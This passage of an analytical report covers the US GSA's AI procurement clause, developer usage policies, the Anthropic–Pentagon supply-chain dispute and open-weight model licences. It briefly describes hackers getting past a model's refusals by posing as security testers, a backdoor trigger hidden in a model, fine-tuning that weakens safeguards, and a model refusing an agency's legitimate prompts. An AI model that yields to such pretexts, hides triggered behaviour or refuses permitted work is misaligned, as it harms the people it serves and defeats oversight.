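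Palantir, which sells a software platform that runs other companies' models, called it "irrational" to hold a platform provider responsible for everything a third party's model does and asked GSA to withdraw the rule. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, which represents firms that sell to the government, argued more moderately that contractors can be responsible only for what they control. It said contractors could not, for example, guarantee a model's neutrality or stop a commercial provider's staff from reviewing content.

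Both companies wanted lighter duties for firms like themselves, and if GSA had accepted both arguments in full, nobody would have been responsible for an open model's behaviour. Nvidia had the better case, because a publisher that never receives the hospital's data cannot protect it. A platform provider like Palantir cannot control how another company trains its model, but it can test models before offering them and decline to sell any that fail.

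### How the final text follows the data

The final text drops the four roles. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an October alert from Wiley, explains that the contractor must pass the clause to subcontractors that design, develop, deploy, operate or monitor a language model that processes government data for the agency. The clause counts a supplier at any tier below the prime contractor as a "subcontractor" only if it "processes, transmits, or handles Government Data". A firm is therefore covered only if it does one of the listed tasks and also handles the data.

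Under the new rule, a firm's duties depend on what it does under the particular contract, so the software firm no longer has to decide whether fine-tuning makes it a developer. A company that publishes a model on the internet does not acquire duties when a stranger uses the model in a government product. Nvidia had proposed almost exactly this in its comment, writing that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship", according to Will's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (2026).

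The table shows how the three versions apply to the triage tool if the host runs the model on its own servers and the developer cannot see patients' messages.

| Version | What brings a supplier within the clause | Host | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Providing, operating or licensing the AI system, even indirectly | Covered | Covered |
| June | Filling one of four roles in the supply chain | Covered | Covered |
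| Final | Doing an AI task and handling government data | Covered | Apparently not covered |

The final result makes sense for security duties, since a developer that never receives the messages cannot leak them. It makes less sense for alignment duties, because the developer built the model's safeguards and decides when to change them.

GSA also narrowed the range of purchases the clause covers. The clause applies to chatbots, agents, document tools and similar products if the language model is a material feature and government data goes into or comes out of it. It does not normally cover a contractor's internal use of AI, so it would seem not to apply when a consultancy pastes an agency's documents into its own staff chatbot. However, the contracting officer can decide otherwise, and other contract terms may protect the documents. The narrower scope reduces the burden on contractors, but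 the documents are just as sensitive in a chatbot that the agency didn't buy.

### The contractor's duties

Under the final clause, the contractor must use "best efforts" to investigate subcontractors before choosing them and to oversee them afterwards. The prime contractor still has to implement the clause, but the duty to oversee subcontractors is milder than in the March draft, which made the contractor responsible for every provider. It is also milder than DoD's requirement that its contractors "require and ensure" the security of their cloud suppliers. If the software firm checked the host's security reports, asked about past breaches and kept records of the answers, it has probably done what GSA expects, even if the host later leaks the data. It is less clear what the firm would owe the hospital after such a leak.

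The contractor must tell the contracting officer within 72 hours of a material violation of the clause. Both drafts set the same limit for reporting security incidents, but a violation need not involve an intruder. For example, the host's engineers would violate the access rules if they read patients' messages out of curiosity. As with the hospital's original reporting clause, the software firm needs a deadline shorter than 72 hours in the host's contract.

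The contractor relies on its flow-down terms, its subcontractors' attestations and its due diligence records to prove compliance. These show that the right documents exist, but a supplier's own statement may be unreliable, as the MORSECORP case showed. GSA has not tried to build anything like DoD's certification programme, which is understandable given that the programme's outside assessments were suspended. However, this leaves the host's actual security largely unchecked by anyone above it in the contracting chain.

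If compliance with the clause depends on how the agency sets up the model, the contractor must also give the agency the guidance, documentation and technical means to comply. This addresses a common problem in such supply chains, where a product is safe only with a setting the buyer doesn't know about.

The clause overrides conflicting commercial terms, including those a user accepts by clicking a button. For example, the host's standard terms might let it keep customers' data for a year after a contract ends, while the clause requires deletion. The hospital can hold the software firm to the clause, but the firm can hold the host to it only if the firm has put the clause into its contract with the host, because the clause's precedence in one contract doesn't change the terms of another. Large hosts may well resist changing their standard terms, so the firm still risks owing the hospital duties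 that it can't enforce against the host, though the problem is smaller than before.

GSA did limit the contractor's liability for decommissioning costs, the expense of removing the system, if the government terminates for cause. The limit is 25% of the value of the affected order, whereas the March draft set none. On a $2 million order, the software firm would owe at most $500,000 for decommissioning.

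PSC had also asked for a phased timetable, which GSA does not appear to have granted. GSA released the final text on September 28 and made it mandatory for new contracts three weeks later. Contracting officers may also add it to existing contracts. GSA issued the clause as a "class deviation", a policy that applies before formal rulemaking, so contractors will have another chance to comment before it becomes a permanent regulation.

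### Exceptions for open models

GSA treats open models differently depending on how much their developers publish. Anyone can inspect the architecture, parameters, code and training data of a "fully open model". An "open-weight model" has public parameters but not public training code or data. The clause's third category, "open-LLM components", covers open-source software that forms part of a system.

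The contractor does not have to pass down the requirements about foreign origin, ownership or control for fully open models and open-source components, but it does for open-weight models. Alibaba's Qwen3, for example, has public weights but not public training data, so if a host ran it for the veterans' hospital, the software firm would have to include these requirements in the host's contract.

This distinction matters little for data security, because once a model runs on the host's own servers, its original developer receives none of the data, whatever it has published. Published training data is more useful for finding hidden behaviour, such as the secret trigger in Qi and colleagues' model, which would be hard to find from the weights alone. GSA therefore has a reason to treat the two kinds of model differently, but the exception will help few developers because few publish everything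 that the definition of a fully open model requires.

Nvidia's main objection no longer applies, because a publisher that handles no government data is not a subcontractor under the final text. The foreign-control terms still bind the firms that run an open-weight model for the government.

### What the duties cover

Most of the clause's firmest duties concern data. In the March draft, the paragraph on the ownership and handling of government data took up more than two of the nine pages. It required suppliers to keep the data separate from other customers' data and within agreed locations, and not to train models on it. The final text also protects "government usage context", GSA's term for records that, alone or combined, reveal how the government works. For instance, a sudden rise in questions about one drug at veterans' hospitals could reveal an unannounced investigation, even if no record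 named a patient. The definition closely resembles a test that Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar at George Washington University, proposed at GSA's listening session in July.

The table sorts the final clause's main operational duties. Several details come from *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026), a technology blog post that recommends parts of the clause to private buyers.

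| Contractor's duty | Type | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| Give hosting, support and maintenance firms only the access to government data that the contract requires | Security | Firm |
| Delete government data and fine-tuned weights at the end of the contract, and document the deletion | Security | Firm, unless the government directs otherwise |
| Give the agency a summary of the system's recorded steps and sources | Conduct | Only for steps that the system performs and records |
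| Report changes that weaken guardrails or make answers less truthful | Alignment | Within seven days of identifying the change |
| Let the agency try a successor model before the old one goes | Alignment | Reasonable efforts |
| Supply tools so that the government can test the finished product | Alignment | Best efforts |
| Design, train and configure the model to give accurate answers | Alignment | Reasonable efforts |

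The deletion duty explicitly covers fine-tuned weights, along with backups and other derivatives, which makes it clearer than HIPAA's on this point. So the software firm could not keep a model trained on the veterans' records by arguing that it had deleted the records.

The conduct duty is modest. The summary of recorded steps helps the hospital's staff supervise the tool, and GSA acknowledges in its text that the summary is "not a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning". But on human oversight, the March draft required only that the contractor provide the means. A contractor could comply even if the hospital's nurses approved proposals without reading them. GSA wrote the clause to bind suppliers, so it unsurprisingly requires little of the government's own staff.

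Although the clause is about safeguarding data, it includes several alignment duties, but none sets a standard that the model must meet. The contractor must report weaker guardrails, but the clause sets no minimum strength for them. A hospital that wants a tool to recognise 99 in 100 heart attacks would have to require that in its own order.

### What became of the "unbiased AI principles"

The most detailed behavioural terms in the March draft concerned political bias. An executive order requires agencies to buy only models that follow "unbiased AI principles", and the draft set out two. A model had to be truthful and acknowledge uncertainty, and be a "neutral, nonpartisan tool" that did not favour "ideological dogmas such as Diversity, Equity, Inclusion". The contractor had to make "commercial efforts" to comply. If the government terminated the contract for noncompliance, the contractor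 had to pay the decommissioning costs. The draft set no such penalty for weaker safety guardrails, which the contractor only had to report.

The civil-liberties groups Electronic Frontier Foundation, Electronic Privacy Information Center, Upturn and Center for Democracy & Technology raised the principles as a main concern in a joint letter on the June draft. Contractors also disliked the principles, partly because nobody could say how to measure neutrality.

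The final text keeps the first principle as a duty to use reasonable efforts to make the model prioritise "accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity". GSA removed the ban on partisan or ideological judgments. Tillipman responded "Hallelujah", according to Will's *'Hallelujah'* (2026), and said the changes reflected how unworkable the requirement had been, technically and contractually. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology expected the shorter version to do much less harm.

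The clause no longer lists the principles, but the government can still ask for documents about how the contractor tests for them and can still assess a model for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry, the Electronic Frontier Foundation's legal director, supported testing for bias but objected that people could read that phrase in very different ways. Anex-Ries warned that an official could still use the accuracy term to pressure a vendor for political reasons.

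The clause gives some basis for their concern. It lets the government suspend use of a model "at any time", whereas the June draft allowed suspension only until the contractor dealt with the problem. A software firm could test its tool for missed heart attacks before selling it, but it cannot test for ideological content without knowing what the next official will count as ideological.

### Changes to the model and government tests

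The March and final texts impose nearly the same duty to let the agency try a successor model. Before replacing a model, the contractor must use reasonable efforts to offer the new one alongside the old for at least 30 days if it is a major version, or 15 if it is a minor one. This would give the hospital time to compare the two on the same cases.

The duty is weaker when a third party controls the replacement, which is usually the case when the contractor is not the developer. The contractor must then pass on the third party's notice within five business days and make best efforts to provide the successor as soon as it becomes available. Zava gives a recent example. On September 30, 2026, Anthropic told developers that it would retire a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on November 30, 61 days later. If the triage tool had depended on that model and the clause had applied, the hospital might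 not have heard until October 7. The software firm would have had 31 days from Anthropic's notice to fine-tune and test the successor if the hospital was to get its full 30 days with the finished product. That might be enough for a well-prepared firm, but not for one that needs clinicians to review thousands of answers.

A model's behaviour can also change without a new version. If the contractor identifies a material change that weakens guardrails, increases bias or makes answers less truthful, it must report this within seven days and explain how it evaluated the change. The deadline starts only when the contractor identifies the change, so a firm that does not test its model may never have anything to report. HIPAA's duty to act on a supplier's violations has the same weakness. The software firm's own fine-tuning may have weakened the guardrails, but the notice duty does not require the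 firm to check.

In the triage chain, the developer probably knows most about such changes. But the software firm has to pass the notice duty to the developer only if the developer handles government data. Otherwise, the firm would have to negotiate that notice separately, as it would for any private customer.

The government's right to run its own tests partly makes up for this. The government needs no contract with the developer to run automated tests on the product as configured for its users, and the results reflect the combined effects of the developer's update, the software firm's fine-tuning and the system prompt. The March draft also let the government keep its test questions private, which would stop a supplier from training on them.

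DoD has no comparably simple way to check a machine shop's computers remotely. But the government only reserves the right to test. As Zava observes, time to evaluate a new model is of little use to a buyer without its own tests. Before the developer announced a change, the veterans' hospital would need realistic cases, a clinician to judge the answers, and the old model's results for comparison.

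## Developers' usage rules and the Anthropic–Pentagon dispute

GSA's clause overrides a developer's usage policy where the two conflict, but most private buyers must accept the developer's rules to use its model. How well those rules work at the hospital depends on whether the developer can see what the hospital does with the model and can cut off its access. In 2026, Anthropic and the Department of Defense had a dispute over a usage policy when Anthropic could neither see what the department did with its model nor cut off the department's access.

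### How the policy reaches the hospital

Amazon's Bedrock service sells access to Anthropic's Claude and other companies' models. A software firm that uses Claude through Bedrock accepts terms from both Amazon and Anthropic. The firm therefore has a contract with Anthropic even if the two have never spoken, which solves the privity problem for one tier.

The hospital has accepted neither set of terms. Amazon's customer agreement deals with this by making the software firm responsible for everyone who uses the service through its account. The firm's contracts with those users must be consistent with Amazon's terms, and if it learns that a user has broken Amazon's terms, it must suspend that user. This is a flow-down duty without DoD's fixed wording, so the software firm must work out which rules matter to a hospital and write them into its own contract. If it leaves one out, the hospital may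 break a rule it has never seen, and the software firm may lose its access to the model.

The table compares the companies' published terms as they stood at the end of 2025. Developers revise these terms often.

| Company | Rule most relevant to the triage tool | Who monitors use | Who can suspend access |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A licensed professional must be involved in tailored medical advice, and a person must review high-stakes medical decisions | OpenAI, which by default keeps API requests and replies for up to 30 days to detect abuse | OpenAI |
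| Anthropic | A qualified professional must review medical output before it reaches a consumer | Anthropic, on its own service | Anthropic |
| Google | Its Gemini API terms rule out clinical practice and medical advice | Google, on its own service | Google, whose cloud terms normally give a customer 24 hours to correct a violation first |
| Amazon (as host) | Its own policy and the developer's both apply | Amazon, through automated checks | Amazon |

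Under these terms, the software firm could build its tool on OpenAI's or Anthropic's model if a nurse reviewed each result, but it could not use Google's API at all. The hospital's conduct duties may change if the firm switches to another developer's model, so the hospital needs to know which developer's model it is using.

The companies also differ on what patients must be told. Anthropic requires public-facing chatbots to disclose that they are AI. Google prohibits customers from passing off generated content as purely human work in order to deceive, and OpenAI's consumer terms contain a similar ban. Anthropic's rule is the easiest to check because anyone can open the tool and look for the notice, while the developer can't easily check the nurse's review.

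### Monitoring and cutting off access

A developer that runs its own model has powers over its users that DoD lacks over a machine shop. It can scan requests automatically, close an account the same day without going to court, and train the model to refuse prohibited requests.

Anthropic described one such case in November 2025. It said that hackers, whom it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state, had used its coding tool against about thirty organisations and had broken into a small number of them. They got round the model's refusals by pretending to work for a security firm that was testing its clients' defences. Anthropic's monitoring detected the activity in mid-September, too late to prevent some of the break-ins. The company investigated for ten days and banned the accounts as it identified them.

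OpenAI said in October 2025 that it had disrupted more than 40 networks that broke its policies since it began reporting on them in February 2024. Such reports show that developers enforce their rules, but they are less useful for judging how well, because each company chooses which cases to publish and cannot count the violations it missed.

A developer sees much less of how its model is used when customers reach it through a host. Amazon says that it does not share customers' prompts with the developers whose models it sells, and that developers cannot access the accounts where those models run. If the hackers had used Claude through Amazon Bedrock, Anthropic would have had to rely on Amazon's checks. The hospital may prefer this arrangement because it helps keep patients' messages private, but the developer loses most of its ability to enforce its policy.

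Cutting off access can also harm people who have done nothing wrong. If one hospital misuses the triage tool and the developer closes the software firm's account, every other hospital loses the tool. OpenAI reduces this problem by asking firms to send an anonymous identifier for each user, so it can block one user without cutting off the rest.

Customers can lose access to a model for reasons unrelated to misuse. In June 2025 the head of Windsurf, a coding company, said that Anthropic had withdrawn most of its direct access to Claude with less than five days' notice, amid reports that OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf. Governments can also cut off access. In June 2026 the US ordered Anthropic to suspend two models, and developers in India lost them overnight, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*.

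### How the Pentagon used Claude

A developer may be unable to cut off access when a customer runs the model on its own closed systems. US defense and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, often through other companies' products. One of these, Palantir's Maven Smart System, used Claude to sort and analyse information, according to *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), a Korean article based on BBC reporting. From March 2025, DoD used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, through Anthropic's partners. That July, it also signed a two-year agreement directly with Anthropic, worth up to $200 million.

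The fullest account of these arrangements is the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. DoD's platform partners agreed to a usage policy looser than the commercial one. It allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

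Anthropic could not enforce either limit, and DoD could have broken both without Anthropic finding out. Once Anthropic had delivered the model to DoD or a prime contractor, it could not read the prompts, change the model or turn it off. Claude Gov had a monitor that scored prompts for risk, but Anthropic could not see the scores and the monitor could not block anything.

Training was the only safeguard that did not depend on access, because a model keeps its trained refusals wherever it runs. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic worked with its partners and the agency to fix this. The government later cited the episode in court, although nothing in the record suggested that the agency considered the refusals malicious or was unhappy with the solution.

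For about two years, DoD did not treat the two limits as a security problem. It gave Anthropic a top secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and it recorded no supply chain risk from the company before March 2026.

### The demand for "all lawful uses"

In autumn 2025 the two sides began discussing Claude's use on GenAI.mil, a DoD platform. DoD asked Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and allow DoD, its contractors and its subcontractors "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two prohibitions. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" terms into every DoD contract for AI services.

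Anthropic argued that the limits followed from what its product could safely do. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told DoD that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could have grave consequences. On surveillance, he argued that AI can do things existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. He accepted that DoD makes military decisions, and repeatedly offered to help it switch suppliers if it could not accept the limits.

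DoD argued that the law already limits what the armed forces may do, and that within those limits the decisions belong to elected leaders and the officials they appoint. Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that DoD would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the company's usage limits.

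Anthropic's case is stronger for weapons than for surveillance. A developer usually knows more than its customer about how often its model fails, so even a customer with far more military experience should take seriously a warning that the model is unfit for a lethal task. A company has no special authority on whether the state should be able to combine and search its citizens' data at scale, which is mainly a political question, but it doesn't need such authority to decline to sell something. DoD's argument is a good reason to reject Anthropic's terms and buy elsewhere, but a weaker reason to force Anthropic to change them.

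The dispute also shows how hard it is to ask questions through an intermediary. On January 3, 2026, US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a blog post summarising the later appeal ruling, Anthropic gave the court media reports that it had raised concerns with Palantir about its technology's role in the operation. Amodei told DoD that Anthropic had no objection to the use. Michael still cited the episode as a reason to doubt that Anthropic's software would keep working in a crisis. Anthropic had no logs, so asking Palantir was one of the few ways it could learn whether DoD was following the policy, and DoD held the question against it.

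### The ban and the two designations

On February 24 Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate the company a supply chain risk, or possibly invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Together, the threats implied that Claude was both a danger to national security and essential to it. Anthropic refused on February 26.

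The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave DoD and some other agencies six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation. He also said that no company doing business with the US military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Read literally, this would have stopped a bolt maker with a defense contract from using Claude to write its marketing.

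Agencies quickly dropped Anthropic's models. GSA removed them from its AI platform, and the State Department told staff to "strip them out as a sub" (subcontractor). The Department of Veterans Affairs suspended Claude on March 3, so a veterans' hospital with a triage tool built on Claude might have lost it that week, even though such a tool has nothing to do with weapons or surveillance. One of Anthropic's partners switched to a competitor's model for its FDA contract.

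Hegseth formalized the designation in early March under two laws. DoD's chief information officer then gave the department 180 days to remove Anthropic's products and told officials to write the prohibition into all current and future contracts with defense firms. DoD was using its contracts to exclude a supplier, much as it uses clause 7012 to pass security duties down the supply chain.

### Two courts, two answers

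Anthropic sued in two courts because different courts review the two laws. It won in one and lost in the other.

| | Section 3252 of the defense procurement laws | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit |
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| How the court read the law | It covers covert sabotage and subversion, not open disagreement over a contract | It covers anyone who may "manipulate" a product so as to "deny" its function, whatever the motive |
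| Why DoD acted, according to the court | To punish Anthropic for its public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Result | Designation set aside on August 27 | Designation upheld, 2–1, on September 25 |

Judge Rita Lin had temporarily blocked the measures in March, writing that if DoD was worried about its chain of command, it "could just stop using Claude" (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*). Her August ruling made the block permanent but left DoD free to choose another supplier. The government conceded that no law supported Hegseth's ban on all commercial activity with Anthropic.

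The government had also changed its account of the danger. In mid-March Michael said that Anthropic could alter Claude or shut it off during an operation. A week later, after Anthropic explained that it had no such access, he discussed only the risk that a future version might contain hidden changes. Lin pointed out that DoD tests each new version and decides when to install it, and that any software supplier could try to hide something in an update.

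The D.C. Circuit took the risk from updates more seriously. Anthropic told the court that Claude had no "kill switch", but the majority answered that Anthropic shapes each new version through training and that DoD cannot use models "trapped in amber". The majority accepted that Anthropic might have noble intentions but held that the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

The majority is right that a developer keeps some control for as long as its customer needs new versions. But under the majority's reading, almost any supplier that trains its model to refuse certain requests could count as a supply chain risk, even if it discloses the refusals in advance. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson made a similar point in her dissent. She argued that "manipulate" should mean deliberate subversion and deception, since it appears in a list with words such as "sabotage". On her reading,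 the law would not cover a supplier that openly enforces its own terms.

The courts' disagreement about DoD's motive is harder to explain by differences between the laws. Hegseth's ultimatum supports the D.C. Circuit, because he tied the designation to the contract term. The risk memorandum supports Lin. Michael wrote in it that the danger had grown partly because Anthropic behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press", which would be irrelevant if DoD objected only to the term. On March 4, a day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal, which makes it hard to believe that he then regarded the company as a likely saboteur.

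In *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), the technology industry association CCIA calls the appeal ruling troubling and warns of uncertainty for contractors. CCIA had supported Anthropic in court, but its concern is reasonable because other suppliers also have usage policies.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not ruled on the request by November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably take the case. Morse's reason was that the full court had reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. Anthropic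 entered December with one designation set aside and the other still in force.

DoD began replacing Anthropic's models without waiting for the courts, and in September its chief technology officer said it had moved about 90% of its classified AI work off them. It had reportedly stopped using Claude by October 5, missing its end-of-August target because so many systems contained it. Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said the change had no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*), but Palantir sells the platform and has an interest in saying so. Even if he is right, replacing one model took the country's largest buyer about seven months, and a hospital with a small IT department would struggle to do it faster.

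### When the buyer is stronger than the seller

Anthropic kept its limits on its own product, but this did not settle what DoD may do with AI, because a buyer refused by one supplier can still pursue the same use with another's model. DoD expanded its work with OpenAI, Google and xAI, and Hegseth had told Anthropic that other vendors had never raised the concerns Anthropic did. OpenAI did announce an agreement that included a "safety layer". Amodei called it "safety theater" in an internal memo that later leaked, though he was writing about a rival that had just won the work.

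Contractors between Anthropic and DoD had to choose between two incompatible sets of terms. A contractor that had accepted Anthropic's policy could not also promise DoD "any lawful use" of a product built on Claude. The health-software firm has the same problem when a hospital asks for more than the firm's host will give, but DoD could ban the supplier, which a hospital can't do.

That power made refusal far more expensive than losing one contract. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with worries about the designation. Anthropic estimated that the full measures would cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026, many times the value of its $200 million agreement. Anthropic was seeking a court order when it gave this estimate, but the government did not rebut it. Henderson warned that any company replacing Anthropic would also have to accept DoD's demands or risk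 the same label. Smaller developers would find it even harder to refuse.

The government has since also weakened developers' ability to enforce their rules by controlling access. Constantin reports that a presidential memorandum in June required vendors to get the government's approval before disabling, degrading or modifying a model that the military depends on. Commanders would understandably want this rule, but it could delay developers in correcting dangerous faults. It also leaves developers few responses to misuse except to complain or refuse to sell the next version.

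A usage policy can work against a strong buyer while that buyer is content with it, as DoD was for two years. Once DoD objected, Anthropic had no logs to prove a violation, no switch to stop one and no regulator to enforce the limits. A European developer would be in much the same position, since the EU AI Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military purposes. If the two limits are worth having, they would be better set in legislation than in a supplier's terms. A statute would bind DoD whichever model it bought, and the limits would come from elected representatives, who DoD said should make such decisions.

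## Licences attached to open-weight models

A developer that lets anyone download its model's weights may not know who has them, whereas Anthropic knew that the Department of Defense had its model. The developer also has no account to close if someone misuses the weights. It passes duties on mainly through a licence, which accompanies the weights and sets the terms for using them.

### How a licence can bind a stranger

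A licence can work as a contract, which binds a downloader who accepts it, for example by clicking a button. It can also work through copyright, because a copyright owner can stop other people from copying the work and can therefore attach conditions to permission to copy it. Anyone who breaks those conditions is copying without permission, even if they never agreed to them. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) explain in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* that open-source software licences rely on this and do not need the user's assent. Privity would therefore not prevent a developer from enforcing copyright conditions, even against users several tiers down the chain.

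Suppose the health-software firm downloads a model, fine-tunes it on triage records and publishes the result, and a second firm builds that version into a product for a hospital. The table compares the software firm's duties under two licences. The first is Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025), which includes the *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy*. The second is a general Responsible AI Licence (RAIL) that BigScience (2022), an open research collaboration, adapted from the licence for its language model BLOOM. RAILs limit how a model may be used but are otherwise permissive.

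| | Llama 4 | BigScience's RAIL |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of the licence | Must go with the model and any product containing it | Must go to everyone who receives the model |
| Limits on use | The firm may not "allow others to use" the model for banned purposes | The firm must put the limits into its own licence or contract as an "enforceable provision" |
| Labels | "Built with Llama" on the product or its website, "Llama" at the start of the new model's name, and a notice file | Prominent notices on changed files; existing copyright notices stay |
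| Medical use | No unlicensed practice of medicine | No medical advice or interpretation of medical results |
| Breach | Meta may end the licence, and the firm must then delete the model | The developer may restrict use "remotely or otherwise"; no general termination clause |

The RAIL is closer to a true flow-down clause, because each firm must bind the next one. Meta instead treats anyone who uses any part of the model as having agreed to its terms, which would include a hospital that has never read them. Meta also supplies the model "as is" and requires the software firm to cover any claims against Meta that arise from the firm's use of the model.

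BigScience's ban on medical advice would probably rule out the triage tool, even if a nurse checked every result. A later RAIL from BigCode, a related project for code-writing models, bans only medical advice meant to replace a professional's, so it would probably allow the tool. BigCode's licence also makes permission conditional on compliance. BigScience's version grants an "irrevocable" copyright licence subject to its terms, so it is less clear what a firm would lose by breaking them.

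These are nearly all conduct duties. Meta's policy prohibits intentionally removing safety measures and requires firms to tell end users about known dangers. A firm that accidentally weakens the model's refusals, as Qi and colleagues did with harmless training data, breaks neither rule if it never tests for the change. BigCode's licence comes closest to an alignment duty, because it requires anyone who shares a modified model to document the changes at least as well as the original developer documented the model. But none of the three licences requires a fine-tuner to repeat the developer's safety tests.

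### Whether the terms survive

Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) carried out the largest study of what happens to these terms, *From Hugging Face to GitHub*. They collected licence labels for 364,917 datasets and 1.6 million models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. They then searched GitHub, where programmers publish code, for projects that used any of 9,112 popular models. They used a program to analyse the code and kept the 136,375 projects that loaded one of these models. They compared each project's licence with that of the model it used.

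Of 362,424 links between a model and a project, 128,568 (35.5%) conflicted with the model's licence. In 85% of these conflicts, the model had a licence written for AI, typically with limits on use, and the project had a permissive licence, which lets people do almost anything. Only 0.4% of projects that used a model with an AI licence had an AI licence themselves.

The result depends heavily on what counts as a conflict. Under two existing sets of rules for comparing licences, the rate fell from 35.5% to 1.1% and 3.2%, but those rules largely leave out limits on use, the terms that matter most here. Still, 35.5% probably overstates the rate of real breaches, because the search looked for code that calls a model by its Hugging Face name. Such code often just fetches the model from its original page, where the original licence still appears, so a programmer who puts a permissive licence on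 the code has not necessarily put one on the model.

Fine-tuned models are a better test, because they contain the original's altered weights. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) examined 320,065 links between a Hugging Face model and one derived from it. The licence changed in 15% of them, or about 48,000 cases, mostly from restrictive licences towards more permissive ones. Models under Google's Gemma licence, which required every recipient to get a copy of it, most often reappeared under Apache 2.0 or MIT, two common permissive licences without that rule. Many of the original models had permissive licences and therefore no restrictions to lose, so the other 85% doesn't show how often restrictions survive. The original's description was also about twice as long, on average, as that of the model derived from it.

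Model publishers and application developers often fail to meet even the simplest licence duties. MIT and Apache 2.0 require little more than keeping the licence text and copyright notices. Yet *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) found that 95.8% of the permissively labelled models it audited lacked the full licence text. Of the applications using models with complete notices, only 5.75% kept those notices. A developer can therefore hardly expect firms to pass on longer terms, such as a page of rules about medical advice.

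Another 2026 audit, Wang, Chen and colleagues' *Hidden Licensing Risks in the LLMware Ecosystem*, found at least one conflict in 52% of the supply chains it examined. That figure includes missing licences and small differences between MIT and Apache 2.0, so it is not the share of AI software that breaks a rule about use. The researchers reported 60 conflicts to the projects concerned, and developers had confirmed 11 and fixed 8 by the time the paper was published.

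Much of this looks like carelessness, since the 2025 audit found that 86.4% of the conflicts between models and projects would disappear if the project chose a different licence.

### Limits on enforcement

If Meta ends a firm's licence, the firm must delete the model, but Meta cannot check that it has done so or recall copies the firm has already passed on. BigScience's right to restrict use remotely has little practical effect when a hospital runs the model on its own servers with no connection to the developer.

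The developer first has to learn of the breach. Chae and colleagues note that publishers of open-weight models often have no practical way to monitor their use. Meta's policy gives an email address for reporting violations, so Meta depends partly on outsiders to notice them. Outsiders are more likely to spot a missing "Built with Llama" label than the lack of a review by a nurse.

It is also uncertain whether copyright protects weights at all. Copyright requires a human author, but a training program sets the weights. Chae and colleagues report no settled precedent but think protection is unlikely. Without copyright, the licence is only a contract, and the privity problem applies again. If the software firm relabels its fine-tuned Llama model as MIT-licensed, the second firm may download it without seeing Meta's terms. Meta could sue the software firm for breach of contract but would struggle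 to enforce its terms against the second firm or the hospital. US courts have generally been sceptical of terms that a website links to without clear notice.

A developer can get better evidence of agreement by asking people to accept its terms before they download. The developers of Apertus, a Swiss model, do this with a separate use policy, according to *Apertus 1.5* (2026). But they release the weights under Apache 2.0, which lets the first person to download the model republish it without the policy. Chae and colleagues argue that Apache's broad permissions do not accommodate limits on use and often override them.

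Legal uncertainty can also deter careful users more than careless ones. *Assessing the Reusability of Public Speech Resources for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) describes Kurdish speech models derived from weights with a non-commercial licence. A developer could use them for research, but no court has decided whether fine-tuning them for another speaker, or converting them to run on a phone, creates a "derivative" under that licence. A cautious developer might therefore give up on the project.

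Finally, someone has to be willing to enforce the terms, which BigScience leaves to each developer that adopts its licence. A developer that gives its model away would gain little money from suing a small firm abroad, so most breaches will probably go unpunished. BigScience argues that limits on use deter misuse even without enforcement, but accepts that they may not be enough. Mitchell (2023), in *Open RAIL M Unclear*, wondered how far the drafters meant to pursue unethical uses and how far to express concern about them.

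### What the leading models require

Most prominent open-weight models of 2026 have licences with few terms to enforce. Many of these models are Chinese, and Chinese models accounted for 41% of Hugging Face downloads in the year to July, according to Guangming Online's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026).

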